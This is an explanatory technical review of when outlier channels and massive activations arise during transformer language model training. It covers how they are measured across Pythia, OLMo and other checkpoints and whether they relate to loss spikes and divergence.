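# When outlier dimensions appear during language model training, and whether they cause loss spikes

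## Outlier channels, attention logits and loss spikes explained

A transformer language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises in turn. In a trained model, most of these numbers are of similar size, but a few positions in the list hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger. Researchers call these positions outlier channels, outlier dimensions or outlier features. A newly initialised model has none; they grow during training. Engineers care about them largely because they make efficient 8-bit arithmetic inaccurate. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem.

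It is still unclear whether outlier channels appear early in training because they are useful, or accumulate late as a by-product of optimisation. Evidence from finished models is mixed. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four extreme values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, and its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) overflowed to infinity. Replacing the same values with their averages did almost no harm. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer exchanges data with the shared vector. The outliers almost disappeared, and the model learned just as well. These findings are compatible because a network can come to rely on something that arose by accident. The finished model's dependence on outliers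 therefore does not settle when or why they grew.

Outlier channels may cause loss spikes, the sudden jumps in training loss that interrupt large runs. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, conjectured that outliers in the early layers helped destabilise OLMo 7B 0724, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Alternatively, outliers and spikes may share a cause, such as growing weights or a learning rate set too high.

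### The parts of the network involved

The vector that a transformer carries for each token is the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a channel. A model of width $d$ has $d$ channels. Each block of the network takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output back:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Here $F_{\ell}$ is either an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. This layout is called pre-norm because the normalisation comes before the computation. The stream is a running sum, so a large value that one block adds stays until a later block cancels it.

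The usual normalisation is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{rms}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

The $\gamma_i$ are learned gains, one per channel. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the channels. Under either scheme, doubling the whole vector leaves the block's input unchanged, so the vector's size makes almost no difference in the forward pass. In the backward pass, however, the gradient that passes through the normalisation shrinks in proportion to $1/\mathrm{rms}(x)$. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) starts its account from this asymmetry.

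It is odd that outliers sit in single channels. Elhage and colleagues point out that blocks read and write the residual stream through full matrices, so rotating the stream and the matrices together would leave the model's function unchanged. A strong feature should therefore spread over all $d$ channels, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude in each. Something in training must treat the channels unequally, and they provisionally attribute this to the optimiser.

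In an attention block, each token produces a query vector and a key vector. The attention logit between tokens $i$ and $j$ is their scaled dot product, $z_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the dimension of the attention head. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. These weights depend only on the differences between logits. With two tokens, a gap of 2 gives the token with the larger logit 88% of the weight, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. When logits grow very large, each token puts nearly all its weight on a single token, a state known as entropy collapse. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) used small models to reproduce the training failures that accompany this growth. A common remedy, called QK normalisation, is to normalise queries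 and keys before the dot product.

Output logits are separate from attention logits. The model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix to get one output logit per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns these logits into next-token probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can on real hardware because of rounding.

Nearly all the models under discussion learn with AdamW, which updates each weight separately:

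$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}+\lambda w\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ means that a small but steady gradient can move a weight about as fast as a large one. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which constantly pulls the weight towards zero, so a weight keeps growing only while the gradient term is larger than the decay term. Values of $\lambda$ are not always comparable across papers. Wortsman and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 and do not multiply it by the learning rate, while the more common form does multiply it and uses 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, both shrink weights equally.

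Number formats matter because outliers and rounding interact. Large runs mostly compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 4 apart. Standard "mixed" precision keeps the master weights in 32-bit form (FP32) and casts them to BF16 for each computation. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) compares this with "true" BF16, which also keeps the output matrix and its optimiser state in 16 bits.

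Eight-bit and four-bit formats generally need a scale factor to fit values into their few levels. The simplest scheme for 8-bit integers, which Dettmers and colleagues describe, maps the largest magnitude in a tensor to 127 and rounds everything else to the resulting grid. One outlier therefore makes the grid coarser for every other value. If most values are 1 and the largest is 30, each 1 rounds to 4 steps, which converts back to 0.94. If the largest is 300, each 1 rounds to zero. The newer microscaling (MX) formats give each small block of values its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. *MXNorm* (McLean, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses those scales in a form of normalisation that takes less computation.

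### Outlier channels, massive activations and attention sinks

Papers often treat three phenomena as one. An outlier channel, in the original sense, is a coordinate with a large magnitude across many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues required a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They found at most seven such channels in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

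A massive activation is the value of one channel at one token. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations appeared only in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They kept nearly the same values whatever the text, from layer 2 until layer 30, so any measurement depends a good deal on the choice of layer.

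The definitions can pick out entirely different channels. Using the older criterion, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. A channel that is enormous at two tokens in a 4,096-token text is large at 0.05% of positions, far short of the 6% that the older criterion requires. Many writers still call it an outlier channel because it is much larger than the others in its layer, so it helps to check whether a reported outlier is large throughout the text or only at its first word.

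An attention sink is a pattern in which a token with little content, usually the first, receives a large share of attention from later tokens. Sinks tend to fall on the tokens that carry massive activations, but they can persist when those activations are much smaller. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without an extra normalisation at the output of each block. The extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered their measure of sinks only from 46.0% to 44.7%. (The "spike" in that title is a massive activation, not a loss spike.) Weights can also have extreme values, and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as a separate class of outlier.

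Fixed cut-offs work badly outside the models they were based on. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of nine open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints saved throughout training. In the smallest model, a few activations stand out just as they do in large models, but they stay well below 100 and reach only 83 times the median, so none would meet Sun and colleagues' cut-offs. In Pythia-12B, the largest activations reach 3,200 times the median.

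A fixed threshold of 6 is also an unreliable test for outlier channels, and model size alone does not explain the differences in counts. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the full criterion to a set of 6-billion-parameter models and found no outlier channels. Even with the threshold lowered to 4.2, most of the models had none. Elhage and colleagues, who counted any channel that ever exceeded 6, found 20 to 60 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels. The counting rule explains part of that gap, but the units must also contribute, because normalisation discards the overall scale of the residual stream and that scale can therefore differ between models.

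Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore drop the thresholds and track the largest activation, whatever its size. But every vector has a largest entry, whether or not that entry is an outlier. To distinguish a real outlier from the top of a continuum, McClendon and colleagues add a measure called isolation, which is the largest ratio between neighbouring channels when they are sorted by magnitude. A value near 1 means there is no gap in the magnitudes.

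### Measuring an outlier

The most common measure in the studies of checkpoints is the max-to-median ratio:

$$r=\frac{\max_i |x_i|}{\mathrm{median}_i\,|x_i|}$$

Researchers compute the max-to-median ratio in at least three ways. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues take the maximum and median over all tokens and channels in a layer. McClendon and colleagues use only the channels of the sink token. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compute the ratio for each token and usually average over tokens. Averaging can hide a massive activation. If one token in 2,048 has a ratio of 10,000 and the others have 10, the average is about 15.

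Kurtosis, the fourth moment of a set of numbers over the square of the second, also comes in two forms. Elhage and colleagues compute it over the channels of each token and average the results. Their baseline is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, because a vector with no special coordinates should look like Gaussian noise; after a random rotation, their activations came out almost exactly there. He and colleagues first compute $s_j$, the root-mean-square of channel $j$ over all $n$ tokens, and then compare channels:

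$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_{t,j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

This measure runs from 1, when all channels are equally large, to $d$, when a single channel dominates. A value of 3 is unremarkable on the per-token measure but a sign of unevenness on the per-channel one. Values are squared before averaging, so massive activations still register even when they are rare. For example, a value of 2,000 at one token in 2,048 gives its channel an $s_j$ of about 44. He and colleagues omit the mean subtraction used in textbook kurtosis and report that this makes no qualitative difference.

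Merrill's norm-sparsity of a vector $x$ is $\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2/\|x\|_1$, where $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares and $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the magnitudes. It equals the RMS divided by the mean magnitude, and its minimum is 1.

These measures behave differently in a small example where one token has 1,024 channels, all of size 1 except for one of size 30. The squares sum to 1,023 + 900 = 1,923, so the RMS is $\sqrt{1923/1024}\approx 1.37$. The fourth powers average about 792, and dividing by the squared second moment, 3.53, gives an uncentred kurtosis of about 225. RMSNorm without gains scales the outlier to 30/1.37, or about 21.9, and every other channel to 0.73. The second column of figures gives the same calculations for an outlier of size 300.

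| Measure | Outlier of 30 | Outlier of 300 | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-to-median ratio | 30 | 300 | none |
| RMS | 1.37 | 9.43 | none |
| Uncentred kurtosis | 225 | 1,001 | 1,024 |
| Norm-sparsity | 1.33 | 7.30 | 32 |
| Outlier after RMSNorm | 21.9 | 31.8 | 32 |

Norm-sparsity barely responds to the smaller outlier, whereas kurtosis has already risen a fifth of the way to its maximum and is close to it by 300. A flat kurtosis curve late in training may therefore mean that kurtosis is too close to its maximum to rise much further.

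The ratio can rise even while the outlier shrinks, which makes it harder to tell whether outliers grow early or late. If the largest channel falls from 100 to 80 while the median falls from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 100 to 160. McClendon and colleagues saw this in a 51-million-parameter model. In its fifth layer, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400, while the outlier peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. The published Pythia trajectories are mostly curves of this ratio, so a late rise in them could mean either that the outlier grew late or that the other channels shrank late.

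### What normalisation limits

The figure of 32 in the table's last row is the square root of the width, and no input can exceed it. The mean of the squares is at least the largest square divided by $d$:

$$\mathrm{rms}(x)^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\;\ge\;\frac{\max_i x_i^2}{d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\max_i|x_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\le\sqrt{d}$$

The bound is reached when every other channel is zero. McLean and colleagues prove it as a lemma and remark that people often overlook it. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so its activation of 2,600 is at most 64 after the next block normalizes it. The learned gains can then raise or lower that value.

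The bound rules out the simplest way for outliers to cause instability, because a huge value in the residual stream cannot by itself make the attention logits grow without limit. Normalisation gives every vector length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gains are applied, so an outlier changes only the vector's direction. The logits can grow without limit only if the gains or the query and key weights grow, though an outlier may still point the vector in a direction that those weights amplify.

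Normalisation does not reduce the rounding error that outliers cause, because it divides all the channels of a token by the same number and so leaves the max-to-median ratio unchanged. In the example, the ratio is still 21.9 / 0.73 = 30, so an 8-bit grid that has to cover the outlier is as coarse relative to the other channels as before.

### Spikes and divergence

Training loss is noisy, so a loss spike needs a statistical definition. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, flags any point more than 5 standard deviations from the expected level. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a later family of models, measures jumps against a rolling median over the preceding 1% of the run. Spike counts from different projects are therefore only loosely comparable.

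Fast spikes rise abruptly and usually recover. Wortsman and colleagues summarise an explanation that does not involve outlier channels. In plain gradient descent, a step of size $\eta$ is stable only while the sharpest curvature of the loss surface stays below $2/\eta$. Training tends to increase the curvature until it exceeds that limit. The loss then jumps, the weights move to a flatter region, and progress resumes. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam behave similarly, but the threshold is different and the optimiser's running averages are also involved.

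In slow divergence, the loss drifts upwards and does not come back down. Wortsman and colleagues mostly studied this kind of failure, and they distinguish two ways it happens. In one, the attention logits grow, which tends to make a run fail early. In the other, the output logits drift to very negative values, and the run fails towards the end of training.

Chen and colleagues describe a delayed failure that wastes an especially large amount of compute. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates followed nearly the same loss curve for most of training, until the one with the higher rate stopped improving and its loss rose permanently. They call this a "time-bomb spike", but it would usually be called a divergence because the loss never recovered. They used high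 learning rates to provoke failure, and their models already had QK normalisation, which rules out attention-logit growth as the cause.

Anyone claiming that outliers cause instability has to specify which kind, because the time scales differ so much. A channel that takes tens of thousands of steps to grow is very unlikely to be the immediate trigger of a brief loss spike, though it might make the run less stable. Outliers could more plausibly contribute directly to slow or delayed divergence, but in those cases outliers, logits and rounding errors may all be rising together, and a loss curve alone cannot separate their effects.

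## Measurements across Pythia checkpoints

Much of the evidence on when outliers appear comes from Pythia, because its developers released the training history along with the finished models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same English text in the same order. Models of 14 and 31 million parameters joined the family later. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Every step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all, whatever the size of the model. Step numbers therefore convert directly into tokens:

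| Step | Tokens seen | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 8.39 billion | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 16,000 | 33.6 billion | 11.2% |
| 64,000 | 134 billion | 44.8% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

Models of different sizes can be at different stages of training at the same step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives 8.2 billion tokens as an example of a compute-optimal amount of text, meaning the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. That is 20 tokens per parameter for Pythia-410M, which reached this point just before step 4,000 and trained on almost 37 times as much text in total. At the same ratio, Pythia-12B reached its optimum only near step 114,000.

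The learning rate also differs, from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the 12B model, so a trend across Pythia sizes is not purely an effect of size. All the models use LayerNorm, Adam and a weight decay of 0.01, whereas 0.1 is more common.

The original Pythia suite has one random seed per model size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine more runs for each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. A new seed changes the initial weights and how text is packed into batches.

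Published dates for when outliers appear in Pythia range from step 1,000 to the end of training. The dates differ mainly because they refer to different events: the first token's vector becomes very large, particular channels become consistently the largest, the largest value grows far above the median, and a gap opens between the largest channels and the rest. Dates for all four events are available for Pythia-410M.

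### Onset

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, followed three quantities through the training of Pythia-410M, 6.9B and 12B. One is the length (norm) of the first token's vector after each layer. Another is the sink rate, the share of a layer's attention heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention on average. For the third, they stack the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ and compute an entropy:

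$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly all of the matrix, a condition called compression. Around step 1,000, the middle layers developed a very long first-token vector, a high sink rate and low entropy, all of which persisted to the end of training.

Step 1,000 is an upper limit on when the onset occurred. The measurements covered steps 1, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and five later checkpoints, with a single word problem about duck eggs as input. The onset could lie anywhere between 2 million and 2.1 billion tokens, and one feature could have appeared hundreds of steps before the others. Nine saved checkpoints, from step 2 to step 512, fall within that range.

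Compression adds no independent evidence here, because it follows mathematically from the long vector. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every vector onto the first token's direction gives a total squared length of at least $M$, so $\sigma_1^2\ge M$ and

$$p_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R}\ge\frac{M}{M+R}$$

If $M$ is nine times $R$, a single direction must hold at least 90% of the total. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a slightly tighter version of this bound. A large $M$ does not force attention sinks to appear in the same way. Across the layers of six finished models, changes in the length of the first token's vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only at 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. The informative result is therefore that long first-token vectors and sinks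 both appeared within about the first 0.7% of training.

A vector can be long because it has many moderately large channels, without any outlier channel. This was apparently the case early in Pythia-410M's training. McClendon and colleagues found an isolation near 1 at their earliest checkpoint, step 1,000, so no gap had opened yet.

Many other things change at about the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the models' answers to benchmark questions stop being random around step 1,000. They note that this matches the 2.5 billion tokens at which earlier work placed the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The internal representations of linguistic features changed fastest near step 2,000, at the end of the learning-rate warm-up. Outliers that appear early could therefore be helping some new ability, but they could also be a side effect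 of the learning rate nearing its maximum.

### Which channels take the lead

McClendon and colleagues ranked the channels of Pythia-410M's sink token by magnitude at checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Channels 357, 130 and 966 held the top three places from about step 4,000 until the end. The order below them was less stable. Ranks at step 8,000 correlated with final ranks at only about 0.5 to 0.7, and one channel stayed in fourth place for a long time but later collapsed.

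The top three channels were 110, 345 and 27 under seed 1, and 424, 584 and 216 under seed 2. No two of the three runs shared a top-three channel. If the top three in each run were drawn at random from the 1,024 channels, there would be no overlap about 97% of the time. The result therefore fits a random draw and makes it very unlikely that the architecture determines which channels rank highest. The seeds change both the initial weights and the text, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The number of sink channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also vary between seeds.

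The leading channels in Pythia-410M were therefore settled by 8.4 billion tokens, roughly where a compute-optimal run for a model of that size would have stopped. Most of the increase in their isolation from other channels came later, so a shorter run might have produced the same leading channels but left them much less extreme.

### How the ratio grows

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the max-to-median ratio in every layer of nine Pythia models, averaging over 10 random sequences from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, with a standard error of about 2%. The final ratio increased with model size, from 83 in the 14M model to 3,200 in the 12B model. Most of that increase occurred by the 1.4B model, which reached 2,350.

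The timing depends on the layer's depth. In Pythia-1B, the ratio in layers 1 to 3 and layer 16 rose quickly, peaked and then declined, while in layers 4 to 15 it was still rising at step 143,000. Most of the other models, especially those with at least 410 million parameters, show a similar pattern, with one to three shallow layers and one or two deep layers behaving differently from the middle layers. In the layers that peaked, the rise took place within the first 60,000 steps, or 126 billion tokens. Whether outliers seem to appear early or late in training could therefore depend on which layers are measured.

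One five-parameter curve fits both shapes. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with weight decay and the normalisation gains, it is

$$r(t)=A\,e^{-\kappa x}\ln x+K,\qquad x=\tau t+t_0$$

where $t$ is the training step. $A$ sets the height, $\kappa$ the speed of the decay and $K$ the level that the ratio eventually approaches, while $\tau$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift the time axis. At first the logarithm dominates and the ratio climbs. Later the exponential takes over and the ratio falls back towards $K$. Setting the derivative to zero locates the peak:

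$$\frac{1}{x}=\kappa\ln x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x\ln x=\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

The peak comes at $x\approx5.7$ for $\kappa=0.1$ and at $x\approx29.5$ for $\kappa=0.01$, so slower decay means a later peak. If the peak falls beyond step 143,000, the layer appears to climb throughout training.

Averaged over all 188 layers, the fit reproduces 98.4% of the variance in the measured trajectories ($R^2$ = 0.984). This shows that outlier growth is smooth and regular, but it is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The curve has five free parameters, and some layers had as few as 27 data points. A simpler formula, the response of a damped spring to a sudden push, also had an average $R^2$ above 0.95 in several model sizes, though only 0.63 in one. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose their curve by looking at the trajectories and left its theoretical basis open.

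The curve is also unreliable as a forecast. They constrained $\kappa$ to be positive, which forces the curve for every layer to peak eventually, yet they write that the middle layers would keep rising if training continued. No Pythia model trained for longer, so the data can't be used to test this, and $K$ is an extrapolation in any layer that was still rising when training ended.

They then tried to predict the five parameters from architectural features such as depth, width and the number of attention heads. Within Pythia, these features helped predict how large the ratio becomes but were almost no help in predicting when. The best model reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on held-out layers for $K$, but only about 0.06 for the time scale $\tau$. Even the result for $K$ may not transfer to a new architecture, because the split was by layer and other layers of the same models were probably in the training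 set.

McClendon and colleagues date the same kind of growth earlier, finding that the max-to-median ratio in Pythia-410M had largely settled by about step 10,000. Part of the disagreement is in how the two studies describe the curve, because a logarithmic climb is steep at first and nearly flat later. The studies also use different medians, which may not fall at the same rate.

### The gap between the leaders and the rest

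Isolation grew long after the max-to-median ratio had levelled off. In Pythia-410M, it rose from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training. Isolation can rise while the max-to-median ratio stays the same. Suppose the five largest channels have magnitudes of 100, 80, 60, 50 and 40, the rest tail off gradually, and the median is 1. The max-to-median ratio is 100, and the largest ratio between neighbours among the five is 1.33. If every channel below the top three then shrinks to 3.5 or less while the median stays at 1, the max-to-median ratio is still 100, but isolation rises to 60/3.5, or about 17.

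Something similar happened in Pythia-410M. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 0.55 to 0.99, as the middle-ranked channels shrank one after another. McClendon and colleagues report that the leading channels gained about 2.9 times what the rest lost. If that figure refers to squared length, as the context suggests, the token's total squared length was about 80% higher at the end than at step 16,000. The leading channels rose over this period and then declined slightly, so they too were still growing well after their identity was fixed.

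At step 16,000, the leading channels were also partly redundant. McClendon and colleagues set channels to zero at the embedding and after every layer, then measured the average attention that later tokens gave to the first token in a 256-token text. Removing one of the top three channels lowered that average by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

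Finding little change after zeroing one outlier therefore doesn't show that outliers are useless, because the others may compensate. However, the test measured attention instead of loss, and it used a checkpoint where the top three dimensions held just over half of the squared length. It is unknown whether the same redundancy persists at step 143,000, when they hold nearly all of it.

### Outlier channels in the last layer

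In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied channels whose activations are extreme on most inputs, which are different from massive activations at the first token. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the last-layer vector it uses to predict the next token. They counted an activation as extreme if it was among the largest 1% in the layer, and a channel as an outlier if its median activation was extreme. By this definition, 36 of the 5,120 channels in the fully trained Pythia-12B are outliers. The maximum possible is 102, because each outlier must have extreme values on at least half the passages.

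The rule is relative, so it measures how consistently a channel is extreme more than how large its activations are. It treats 1% of activations as extreme at every checkpoint, and an outlier count near zero means only that these activations are scattered over many channels. Most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. Some coincide with unusually large gains and biases in the final LayerNorm, so that LayerNorm probably helps to create them.

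Macocco and colleagues ran two opposite ablations to find out what these channels do. Setting the 36 outliers to zero lowered the finished model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing 36 random channels made no visible difference. When everything except the outliers was set to zero, accuracy fell to 4.7% and the model predicted only 195 distinct tokens. It predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015.

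The explanation lies in the output logits. The logit of token $t$ is a sum over channels, which splits into a part from the set $O$ of outliers and a part from all the others:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}c_i\,u_{t,i}+\sum_{i\notin O}c_i\,u_{t,i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ and $u_{t,i}$ is the corresponding entry in the output matrix. In Pythia-12B, the outliers add about 5 to the logit of "the" even in passages where the model chooses "States". The other channels have to outweigh this constant contribution whenever a rarer word fits better.

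The same ablation at earlier checkpoints gives a history of this mechanism:

| Step | Outlier channels | Of these, in the final set | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens, full model | Distinct tokens, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 667 | 671 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 2,774 | 2,790 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% | 5,168 | 5,322 |
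| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 6,071 | 6,463 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 6,105 | 6,756 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% | 6,472 | 7,466 |
| 8,000 | 35 | 9 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 6,694 | 8,121 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 6,965 | 8,878 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 7,346 | 10,466 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |

At step 500 the model had only one outlier channel but already overpredicted frequent words such as "the", "that" and "and". This tendency therefore appeared before the other outlier channels, which became responsible for it later. This is evidence against the idea that the model needed outlier channels to learn to guess frequent words, though they may still be an efficient way to store that tendency.

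Outliers became numerous at around step 3,000, when removing them still had almost no effect on accuracy. The effect then grew even as the number of outlier channels fell. Zeroing 42 channels at step 5,000 lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while zeroing half as many at step 64,000 lowered it by 5.4. Over the rest of training, the full model's accuracy rose by 1.9 points while the ablated model's fell by 1.4, so the later gains depended on the outliers.

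The set of outliers also changed considerably. Only 12 of the 42 outliers at step 5,000 are in the final set of 36, and half of that final set were not outliers at step 64,000. Pythia-410M's top three outliers, by contrast, were fixed early, but the two results do not conflict because the models, layers and selection rules all differ. At least in the last layer, many outlier channels appear within the first 3% of the run, and the model's reliance on them keeps growing for the rest of the run.

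### What checkpoints cannot show

All of these studies analyse saved models without training them further. An ablation can show what a network uses at a given checkpoint, but why a channel grew depends on the updates between checkpoints. McClendon and colleagues tried to estimate those updates by recomputing gradients on Pythia-410M and approximating Adam's running averages from fresh text. The forces on channels that survived overlapped with those on channels that later collapsed, so the measurement did not explain why some channels survived and others didn't. Their causal claim about weight decay comes from models they trained themselves.

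The choice of checkpoints can also produce an apparent pattern of change over training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns features of the output matrix rather than outlier channels. It uses a crosscoder, a method that learns one dictionary of features from many checkpoints at once. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features peaked early and decayed when the dictionary included checkpoints near initialisation, compared with 0.02% when it started at step 256. The difference came from including the early checkpoints when fitting the dictionary. When they were cut from the first dictionary's trajectories only after fitting, 25.4% of the features still showed the pattern.

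This problem does not affect a max-to-median ratio, which is calculated separately for each checkpoint, but it might affect a peak date taken from a fitted curve. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues used at least 37 regularly spaced checkpoints per model. If they used exactly 37, the checkpoints were about 4,000 steps apart, which would leave very few in the period when outliers first appear.

Loss spikes are even harder to study this way. After step 1,000, neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a spike can begin and recover between them. Even if outliers were larger at the checkpoint after a spike than at the one before, they could have grown before the spike, during it or in the recovery.

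Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M Pythia model would be worth examining, because they were the only runs with loss spikes among the 50 that van der Wal and colleagues analysed. Both finished with unusually low accuracy. The researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their norm and variance, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two unstable runs left that sequence long before their benchmark scores dropped. The spread of their weights' singular values rose as they left it.

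This suggests that something in the weights had changed well before the damage was visible, but it does not point to outlier channels, since the statistics summarise only the weights, not the activations. It was also not a practical early warning, because predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. McClendon and colleagues' comparison of winning channels in Pythia-410M covers only the default run and seeds 1 and 2, so it omits both runs that spiked.

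## Measurements in OLMo, BERT and other models

The Pythia models all follow much the same training recipe, so the timing of their outliers could be specific to it. In other model families, which researchers have measured less thoroughly, outliers also appear early wherever the checkpoints start early enough to show them. In several of these models, they keep growing until late in training. The layers and tokens where they occur vary a great deal.

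### Growing outliers in a shrinking network

Merrill's analysis of OLMo 7B 0724 is the closest counterpart to the Pythia studies. At each checkpoint, Merrill ran the model on 500 documents from the Pile, an open text collection, each truncated to 2,048 tokens, and recorded each layer's activations.

Excluding the embeddings, the mean magnitude and root-mean-square of the network's weights both fell throughout training. Activation norms also fell, except in the last layer, where they levelled off. Merrill and others had earlier found that the weights of T5, an older Google model, kept growing. Merrill lists weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and model size as possible reasons for the difference.

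The ratio of the largest weight to the median rose during training, but norm-sparsity fell at first and began to rise only after step 40,000. The two measures can move in opposite directions because norm-sparsity depends on the whole distribution. Normally distributed weights have a norm-sparsity of about 1.25, so it can fall towards its minimum of 1 even while a few weights grow relative to the rest. Merrill suspects that many weights with large initial values shrank early in training. In the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first vector, norm-sparsity rose almost steadily from the start.

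For activations, both measures rose early in training, most strongly in the embedding layer and the layers just after it. Merrill also found that 10 activations in the embedding layer had final magnitudes larger than any at initialisation. Each layer past layer 12 had at most one such activation, and usually none.

A falling median raises the max-to-median ratio but doesn't affect this comparison with the initial range, so the 10 activations in the embedding layer actually grew. In a deep layer where no activation exceeds the initial range, any rise in the ratio must come from typical channels shrinking.

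The embedding layer looks up one fixed vector per token before any attention takes place, so an outlier there can't depend on the token's position in the text. These outliers are therefore probably outlier channels in the original sense, rather than massive activations at the first token. Merrill's figures could easily miss massive activations if they are averages over tokens, which the post does not specify.

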